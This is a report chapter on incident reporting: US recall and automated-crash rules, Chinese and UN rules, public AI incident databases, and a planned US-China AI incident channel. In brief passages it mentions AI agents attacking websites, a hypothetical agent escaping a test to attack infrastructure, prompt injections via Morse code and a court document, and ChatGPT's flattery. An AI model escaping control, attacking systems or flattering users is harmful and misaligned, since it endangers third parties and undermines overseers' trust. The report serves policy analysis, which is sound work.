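A manufacturer that decides to conduct a safety recall or other safety campaign abroad must tell NHTSA within five working days if it offers an identical or substantially similar product in the United States. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the same deadline when a foreign government makes the decision, even if that decision is not final. Small manufacturers and makers of tyres, trailers and child seats must also report, according to NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns*.

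A Japanese carmaker that decides on a Monday to replace a brake part in cars it sold in Australia must tell NHTSA by the following Monday if it sells a similar car in the United States. This applies even if the carmaker believes American roads or weather make the fault harmless. The report must identify the matching American products. If a foreign government made the decision, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires a copy of it, with an English translation. The carmaker can send details later if they are not ready in time.

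Each year, manufacturers must also identify which of their foreign vehicles are substantially similar to American ones, so most of the product matching is done before anything goes wrong.

The duty covers campaigns, so a death abroad does not trigger it. NHTSA's separate early warning reports are quarterly and include a foreign death only if someone makes a claim against the manufacturer. Medical device companies, by contrast, often have to report individual injuries abroad.

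There seems to be no published estimate of how many American recalls began with a foreign campaign report. One case suggests that American regulators can still learn of foreign safety actions late. In September 2009 Toyota sent distributors in Canada and 31 European countries instructions for repairing accelerator pedals that could stick. It did not report the defect to NHTSA until January 2010, and later paid $16.4 million to settle the agency's claim that it had reported the defect in American vehicles at least four months late. The foreign instructions were still useful to NHTSA as evidence of what Toyota knew and when.

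China has a similar rule. Its recall regulations, in force since 2013, require carmakers to file information about their recalls in other countries.

### Reporting automated driving crashes in the United States

The TREAD duty starts only when somebody has decided that a product needs fixing. For automated driving, NHTSA has since 2021 required companies named in a Standing General Order to report individual crashes before anyone knows whether there is a defect. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

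The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. The 106 companies on the list include manufacturers, software suppliers and operators of automated fleets. Private owners do not have to report. A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road in the United States and the system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

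| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | Not reportable |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | Not reportable |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Not reportable |

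The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or an unverified customer complaint counts as notice. A company therefore cannot gain time by waiting for its lawyers to confirm what happened, as a frontier developer might try to do under California's AI law. It can face penalties of $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

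Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency relaxed this deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. A very short deadline makes sense only if the agency receiving the report is ready to act on it.

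NHTSA publishes the reports every month, so regulators in other countries can download them. But a company may ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An engineer abroad would need these details most. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency cannot release confidential items to third parties, including state governments. Presumably it could not release them to foreign regulators either.

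In the same document, from May 2026, NHTSA turned down requests to add near misses and total mileage. It argued that adding near misses would increase the burden on companies and that the order is an early warning mechanism, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage once it investigates a particular company. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, but without the mileage, nobody else can turn the counts into rates.

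### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a video call with NHTSA the next morning. Cruise's staff summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the crucial part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its first report under the order. It left out the dragging, although the form asked for details from before, during and after the crash. Its second report, on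 11 October, also left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first report that described the dragging to 3 November.

SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that Cruise had also sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, and that the agency discovered the omission by watching it. Besides the $1.5 million penalty, Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation. It also added details to four older reports on low-speed crashes.

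Someone who read only the first two reports would have concluded that another driver had caused a collision the Cruise car could not avoid. For a month, the reports left out the most useful lesson for other developers, which is that a car must check for a person underneath before it moves again. Cruise was preparing a robotaxi service in Dubai at the time, and the American order did not require it to tell the authorities there.

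Companies may have learned from the penalties to write fuller accounts, but the video showed that this one was incomplete. Regulators should likewise ask AI developers for activity logs along with the written summary of an incident, to check the summary against them.

NHTSA also made Cruise report its mileage by zip code every 90 days, along with the number of vehicles, whether they had safety drivers, and a summary of every important software update. These reports would have supplied the exposure data missing from the general order and the update history missing from medical device codes. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business less than three months later, leaving little time to learn from the data.

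### Chinese rules on automated vehicle accidents

China has separate rules for tests of automated vehicles and for driver assistance in cars sold to the public. Under national test rules from 2021, a company has 24 hours to tell the city and provincial authorities about an accident that causes death, serious injury or damage to the vehicle. It must send a full analysis of the cause within five working days after the police decide who was responsible. Test vehicles must store data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident. The American order does not require an analysis of the cause, so Chinese officials should get better information about the accidents reported to them.

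In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice that tightened their supervision of driver assistance, covering approvals, software updates, recalls and how carmakers report accidents. A month later, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway. According to the timeline Xiaomi published, driver assistance was on until seconds before the impact. In September 2025, the company recalled more than 110,000 SU7s and updated their software because the assistance system could fail to recognise or warn of hazards in some extreme situations on motorways.

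Anyone abroad could read about this recall, but the TREAD Act did not require Xiaomi to report it to NHTSA, because Xiaomi does not sell cars in the United States. Chinese authorities do not appear to publish individual crash reports as NHTSA does, so foreign engineers mainly learn about failures that lead to recalls or make the news.

China is also writing a national regulation on automated driving. Its representative told a United Nations working group in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the draft UN rules and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

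### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules were issued as two texts with similar content because countries belong to two treaties on vehicle standards. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals of new vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

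Both texts require a manufacturer to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which is based on the draft, explains that the manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles on the road, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, reports must cover "critical and significant occurrences", and vehicles must be able to record relevant data.

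Reporting matters more here than in traditional vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafters relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its cars can handle flooded roads, but they repeatedly stall in floods. Regulators have no flood test to repeat, so they depend on the manufacturer to report that its argument was wrong.

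As of December 2026, the UN rules did not yet bind anyone. United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around 30 January 2027. The global technical regulation already exists, but it has no force in a country until that country adopts it. According to NHTSA (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of the regulation, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

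| | Regulation No. 185 (1958 agreement) | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (1998 agreement) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Not a member | Not binding until adopted in national law |
| European Union | Applies from about 30 January 2027, unless the EU objects or opts out | Not binding until adopted in EU law |
| China | Not a member | Not binding until adopted; national regulation under way |

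The EU will therefore probably be the first of the three to apply the new reporting duties. Its own 2022 rules already require makers of fully automated vehicles to report on the vehicles' safety after approval.

Even a country that applies the UN rules may struggle to use the reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the working group has postponed the practical implementation of monitoring, so authorities may disagree at first about which occurrences are "significant". At the January meeting, the British representative said, in answer to a question from Switzerland, that the expertise requirements for approval authorities do not apply to countries that merely accept another country's approval. Such a country could therefore have thousands of automated cars on its roads and nobody qualified to assess a report about them.

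### How a comparison of two fleets can reverse

The numbers in this example are invented. Countries A and B each have one fleet of driverless cars. Country A requires a report on every crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage, while country B requires one only if somebody goes to hospital. Country A's fleet has 100 reported crashes in a year, 12 of which sent somebody to hospital.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Which fleet looks worse |
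| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 100 | 8 | A, by 12.5 times |
| Reports per million miles | 5 | 2 | A, by 2.5 times |
| Hospital crashes | 12 | 8 | A, by 1.5 times |
| Hospital crashes per million miles | 0.6 | 2 | B, by 3.3 times |

Fleet A drove 20 million miles and fleet B drove 4 million. If an analyst corrects only for the mileage or only for the different thresholds, fleet A still looks worse. Correcting for both makes fleet B look worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if the fleets were equally safe, fleet B would have eight or more of the 20 hospital crashes only about 1% of the time.

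Even this comparison could be unfair to fleet B. Suppose fleet B drives only in cities, while fleet A drove 5 million miles in cities and 15 million on motorways. Suppose also that 10 of fleet A's 12 hospital crashes happened in cities. Both fleets would then have the same city rate of two hospital crashes per million miles. This is why it was sensible to ask Cruise for mileage by zip code.

NHTSA's own figures could similarly mislead someone into thinking that automated driving is more dangerous than Level 2 assistance. The agency expects about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on Level 2 assistance, but 2,615 of the automated driving reports concern minor crashes that would not be reportable for Level 2 systems. Without those, automated driving has only 2,810 reports. Neither comparison shows which is safer, because the order does not collect the miles driven with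 either kind of system.

### What would suit AI models

The TREAD Act's duty to report foreign safety campaigns would be fairly easy to adapt to AI. A developer that withdraws, restricts or repairs a model for safety reasons would have five working days to tell regulators in every country where it offers that model. The developer's own decision would trigger the duty, so nobody would first have to settle whether the harm was severe enough or whether the model caused it. Some developers might avoid formal decisions so that they had nothing to report, much as Firestone's lawyers were wary of replacing tyres. Extending the duty to cover decisions by foreign governments, as the TREAD Act does, would close part of that gap.

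Carmakers usually run safety campaigns country by country, but a developer can change a hosted model for all its users in one evening. An AI rule should therefore cover safety repairs everywhere, not just abroad. Developers also adjust their models constantly, so regulators would have to exclude routine changes, perhaps by asking only about repairs that follow an incident or near miss.

The yearly list of similar vehicles is worth copying too. A developer could list the products and versions it knows use each of its models, so a regulator who heard about a repair to one product would know which others to check. The list would be badly incomplete for an open-source model.

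These duties would not cover developers that don't sell in a country, just as the TREAD Act does not cover Xiaomi. China limits sending data to foreign authorities, so a Chinese developer that does sell abroad would probably find it easier to send a short notice that it has disabled a feature, with the reason, than to send activity logs.

Exposure should be easier to measure for AI than for cars, since many developers already meter use to charge for it. They could report every three months how many tasks their agents ran, by type of task and degree of human supervision. The reports should also include the agents' hours of operation, because a count of tasks would treat a ten-second answer and a ten-hour programming job as equal. If companies object that these figures are trade secrets, regulators could keep the totals confidential and publish only the incident rates.

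Incident rates could still penalise the most careful companies, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents per million tasks than one that barely monitors them. Crash rates have less of this problem because other people usually notice crashes. To compare developers, regulators should therefore prefer counts of events that customers would notice anyway, such as deleted records. They should use the other counts mainly to follow one developer over time, provided its monitoring has not changed much.

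## Learning from public records of AI incidents

NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, but the public cannot read the AI incident reports that companies file in California, the EU or China. Unless a company publishes its own account, people elsewhere depend on public databases, which draw mostly on news stories. Three of the main databases are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

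### How the databases collect incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document about an alleged harm or near harm involving AI. Editors decide whether to accept each submission and whether it describes an incident already in the database. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. By mid-November, the newest entry on its front page was number 1828.

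Editors match reports to incidents by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The software compared the meaning of a new report with each existing incident and ranked the likeliest matches. Using the full text rather than titles alone raised its scores on the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points. But every report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not measure how well the software would recognise a new incident.

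AIAAIC also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them, but it covers controversies as well as incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points to an entry about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which did not result from any AI system's behaviour. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 AIAAIC entries, the most recent figure available.

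The OECD's monitor is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins.
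3. Another model writes a summary and adds details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
4. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD gives two figures, 10 and 30, for the number of incidents and hazards its monitor records each day. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit filed months after an accident could therefore create a second entry for the same accident.

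In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. This is far more than the other two databases listed, but it is not a count of distinct failures. The monitor had two entries dated 4 December for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused by investors' fears about AI and encryption. It listed a speech by the head of MI6, the British intelligence service, as a hazard because she warned of catastrophic risks from AI. It also labelled an attempted romance scam in Taiwan an incident, although it looks more like a hazard under the OECD's own definitions because bank staff and police stepped in before the victim lost any money.

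### The OECD's common reporting framework

In 2025 the OECD proposed a standard form that could improve on news stories. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
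- how the AI system is related to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- the severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, its developer and deployer, any link to the model or its training data, and the steps to reproduce the incident. Keeping these optional makes reporting easier for members of the public, who may not know the answers. However, a report could meet every requirement without identifying which system failed, where, or when.

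Regulators may make more fields mandatory, and should at least require companies to give the system's name and version. The form also offers only a choice between levels of use, such as "pilot project" and "widespread deployment", with no field for how much people use a system.

No government appears to have adopted the framework. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it and planned to let the public submit reports to the monitor in the same format. According to the OECD's description of its methodology, this submission process is still in development, although the monitor already labels news stories with some of the framework's criteria.

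### One accident in two databases

In an early entry in the AI Incident Database, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to the database's description, 24 workers went to hospital, but according to the headline of one linked report, 54 needed treatment. Both figures can be correct, but an analyst who read only the description would miss more than half of the people affected. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* represented each incident by a single article, so the choice of article could also affect what it captured.

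Suppose AIAAIC recorded the same accident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two databases as they stood in May 2024 and found only six fields in common. The table applies that comparison, and the gaps identified in Agarwal and Nene's other paper, to the warehouse accident.

| Information about the accident | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
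| --- | --- | --- |
| Title, description and date | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's role as deployer, and the robot's developer | Yes | Yes |
| The workers as the harmed group | Yes | No |
| Country and industry | No | Yes |
| Name and purpose of the robot | No | Yes |
| Version of the robot's software | No | No |
| Severity and cause | No | No |

The sixth shared field is an identification number, which each database assigns separately, so a computer would have to match the entries by title, description, date and company names. An engineer at another warehouse who read the combined entries would still not learn why the robot punctured the can.

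The AI Incident Database does have classification schemes for some of the missing details. Kumar and colleagues note that these include causes and an AI system's autonomy, but editors don't have to fill them in.

Incidents are hard to classify after the fact because news stories leave out so much. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to label entries from the AI Incident Database. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read reports on ten incidents and rated ten types of harm in each. The kappa for their severity ratings was only 0.31, even though this version of kappa gives partial credit for close ratings. For the EU AI Act's risk categories, it was 0.56.

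Several language models matched the experts' final severity ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other. On the EU categories, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. The researchers improved the instructions until one model reached the experts' level, but they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for other incidents.

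### Why more entries need not mean more danger

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor for cases in the United States in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They also used OpenAI's figures on its users and its models' responses to estimate how often this happened.

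| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot also responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |

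Most of the OECD's 77 entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and self-harm. The 12 entries in the AI Incident Database included three safety tests and three general stories. After the researchers removed these, both databases showed that cases had tripled, but their case counts still differed.

According to the estimates, the total number of bad responses rose, but their share of the relevant conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who saw only the databases might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, when each conversation had probably become safer.

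The estimates are rough, because the researchers assumed that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users, may be more harmful than ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining 32%, the trend was too unclear to classify.

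The OECD partly corrects for growing media attention by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and this share has fallen. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage. But the incident share would also fall if the media published many more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI were no safer.

### What the news leaves out

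*Scheming in the wild* points out that journalists favour stories that are new, emotional or deadly. Slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event to report. In every incident covered by *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the account came from journalists, companies, regulators or people involved in lawsuits, never from a child.

Media attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two opposing effects in the AI Incident Database. Growing interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the number of entries could stay stable even as failures increase.

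Editors' choices also affect which incidents a database records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, up from 108 in the roundup for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and searched older local news for similar cases. The search uncovered incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored, but it does not show that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI failures.

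### Comparing China, the EU and the United States

Agarwal and Nene's comparison of the two databases has the clearest published country figures. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents in May 2024, 424 were labelled United States, 59 United Kingdom and 53 China. The comparison lists only the most common labels and gives no total for the EU. No member state is on the list, so none had more than 18 incidents labelled with that country alone. The OECD lets users filter its monitor by country, but an EU total would require adding up the member states' figures and counting events that appear under several of them only once.

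By these figures, the United States had eight times as many incidents as China and more than 30 times as many per person. They do not show that American AI fails more often, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

AIAAIC has one-eighth as many entries for China as for the United States, but AI could still be causing harm more often in China. If people in both countries used AI equally and AIAAIC captured 16 times as large a share of American harms, AI in China would be causing harm twice as often. Nobody knows the real shares, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap. Agarwal and Nene found that the news outlets supplying the most reports to the AI Incident Database were all American or British, and that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents.

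Country labels can also be ambiguous or missing. An AIAAIC label can refer to the country where an incident originated or the one where it mainly had effects. If someone in Finland used an American chatbot to plan an attack, the incident could be labelled with either country. The OECD's entry on the European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic has no country label.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, Google's parent company. Both have enormous numbers of users and constant press coverage, so their high counts are weak evidence of how safe their products are.

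### What public records can teach

Public databases are much better for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring how often they happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. The entries from May to July 2026 include a message in Morse code that reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens, and a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court document that was reportedly meant to manipulate the court's AI system. Developers in any country can test their own products against both techniques.

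The same entries describe fabricated citations in several legal systems. American lawyers filed documents citing court cases that did not exist, an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents, and a South African government policy paper reportedly contained fictitious references. None of these would clearly count as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California. A court in Kenya could still learn from them and require lawyers to check every citation.

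Some entries draw on first-hand sources. In November 2026 the Japanese city of Toyooka announced that an automated bus had swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The notice gives the exact time and place, but the cause was still under investigation when it was published. A foreign engineer won't learn the cause of the crash from the entry unless an editor later adds the findings.

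Companies rarely explain publicly why an AI incident happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. The paper concludes that the database falls short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's mistakes, but is valuable for studying how companies and governments react to harm. For example, it found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI receive more substantial responses than individual users do.

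Few incidents in the database have been officially investigated and reported in detail. The first death of a pedestrian hit by an automated car is an exception, and it shows how much a good investigation adds. Official investigators published detailed reports, and a researcher used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

### What only developers' records can show

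In October 2026, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch published a report on the events, and the AI Incident Database added it. Epoch did not name the models in the report because it had not independently verified which were involved, so a developer who read it could not tell whether its own model was responsible.

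*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the records that could answer such questions. Activity logs show the instructions an agent received, its written reasoning and what it did with each tool. Other documents describe its training, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to tools. If an agent sent a customer's private data to a stranger, the logs could show whether a web page contained a hidden command, the agent misunderstood its user, or a security filter failed. Each cause needs a different fix, but a news story might describe all three the same way.

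Even complete records do not always show what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company had every internal record, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in combination. Outsiders could easily see the flattery but could not have tested that explanation without access to the training data and earlier versions of the model.

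Developers also hold the usage figures that public databases lack. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the rate of bad responses about self-harm only because OpenAI had published the share of users who discussed suicide and information on how its models responded. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If other developers released such figures every year, in the same format, researchers could compare chatbots without seeing private conversations.

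## Warning another government about a serious AI incident

A government whose power grid is under attack from an AI agent that escaped from a test abroad needs a warning within hours, probably before anyone knows why the agent escaped. Yearly figures on chatbots, though helpful to researchers, would be no use to that government.

A warning differs from a report meant for later learning in its contents as well as its speed. The report should explain the cause and identify the model's version, and it can usually leave out the victim's name. The warning has to tell recipients what to look for and what to do, such as which internet addresses to block. A warning may turn out to be wrong, but the sender can correct it, and the error does less damage than it would in a report that analysts will code and count for years.

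Reporting laws do little to get warnings to other countries. If a Californian developer discovered that its agent was guessing passwords at power companies in Japan and Brazil, the state's law would provide no procedure for warning either country.

### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which develop the most capable models, agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The system was for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

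Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington a few days later. Both governments then published short accounts of what they had agreed: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text (English version) |
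| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese text has "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration uses SI as its name for AI in general. But it could cause trouble if an official took the American term literally and decided that a fault in ordinary hospital software was not an SI incident. Neither text defines an incident, which is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give.

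*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that a week after the announcement, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. The two governments had apparently agreed at the summit to have a channel, but not on how it would work. Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists and other non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

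In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the channel as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. On that description, the United States would warn China about an American model, but neither government would have to report a failure it noticed in the other's model.

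Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen later that month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

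By early December the two governments had apparently still not published the most important details: which incidents call for a warning, who answers it, how quickly they must reply and what they should do next. They may have agreed on some of this privately.

### What the channel could do, and why it might fail

The best argument for a channel between governments is that one country could mistake another's accident for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese port, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American addresses and be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered it. A prompt call from Washington could explain what had happened and help the port shut the agent out. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts between Washington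 and Moscow as a precedent. But he thinks the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so they could still misread an accident.

Governments could also use the channel to ask questions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, so the American government could not have warned anybody during that time. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing could have asked whether any American developer was running agents that behaved this way, and OpenAI might have checked its logs sooner.

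Brown reports that Bessent gave another reason for cooperation in an interview on *The Axios Show*. He said China had not realised how powerful its own open-source models were, and that people anywhere could now import models 80% or 90% as capable as American ones, "without guardrails". He thought an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to change minds in Beijing. An American official's account is weak evidence of Chinese officials' motives, but both governments would clearly want to know if a terrorist group had adapted one of these models to make a weapon.

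Distrust could keep either side from using the channel. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, described a modest start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. American officials also want to keep the commitments small. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

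A warning can also give the recipient valuable intelligence. If the United States warned China that an agent had found an unknown flaw in power-grid software, it would reveal the flaw, the agent's abilities and perhaps how American staff had noticed. The recipient could use all of this against other countries. The sender can reduce the risk by first advising the recipient to disconnect certain equipment and explaining why only after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. But a recipient that gets no explanation may suspect a trick, especially since a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Chinese companies also face limits on sending data to foreign authorities, so the Chinese government would have to approve sharing any evidence from their logs.

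Even a good channel fails if the other government does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI channel between technical staff might be less affected by such disputes than one between ministers, though superiors could still order the staff not to reply. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls and notices about minor incidents would build that habit and show each side how long the other takes to respond.

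### When a warning is worth sending

Governments should often warn each other about things that will probably turn out to be harmless. Let p be the probability that a danger reaches another country, L the harm that a warning would prevent there, and C what the warning costs the sender in secrets, embarrassment and staff time. The two countries together gain from the warning, on average, if

p × L > C

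Suppose, for illustration, that a warning costs the sender $5 million and could prevent $1 billion in damage. The warning is worth sending if the probability that the danger will spread is above 0.5%, so a country that waited until that probability passed 50% would wait far too long.

The sender bears C, however, while the recipient avoids L. A self-interested government would stay silent even at a probability of 50%, unless it expected useful warnings in return or feared how the other country might react to discovering the incident on its own. Too many false alarms would also raise C, because recipients would learn to ignore the channel. The two sides therefore need to agree on criteria in advance.

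Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and kept those that recurred and that officials could realistically apply:

1. **Cause.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. **Scope.** Does the law exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
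3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
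6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. **Near miss.** Did someone narrowly avert an incident that revealed a weakness relevant to other systems or countries?

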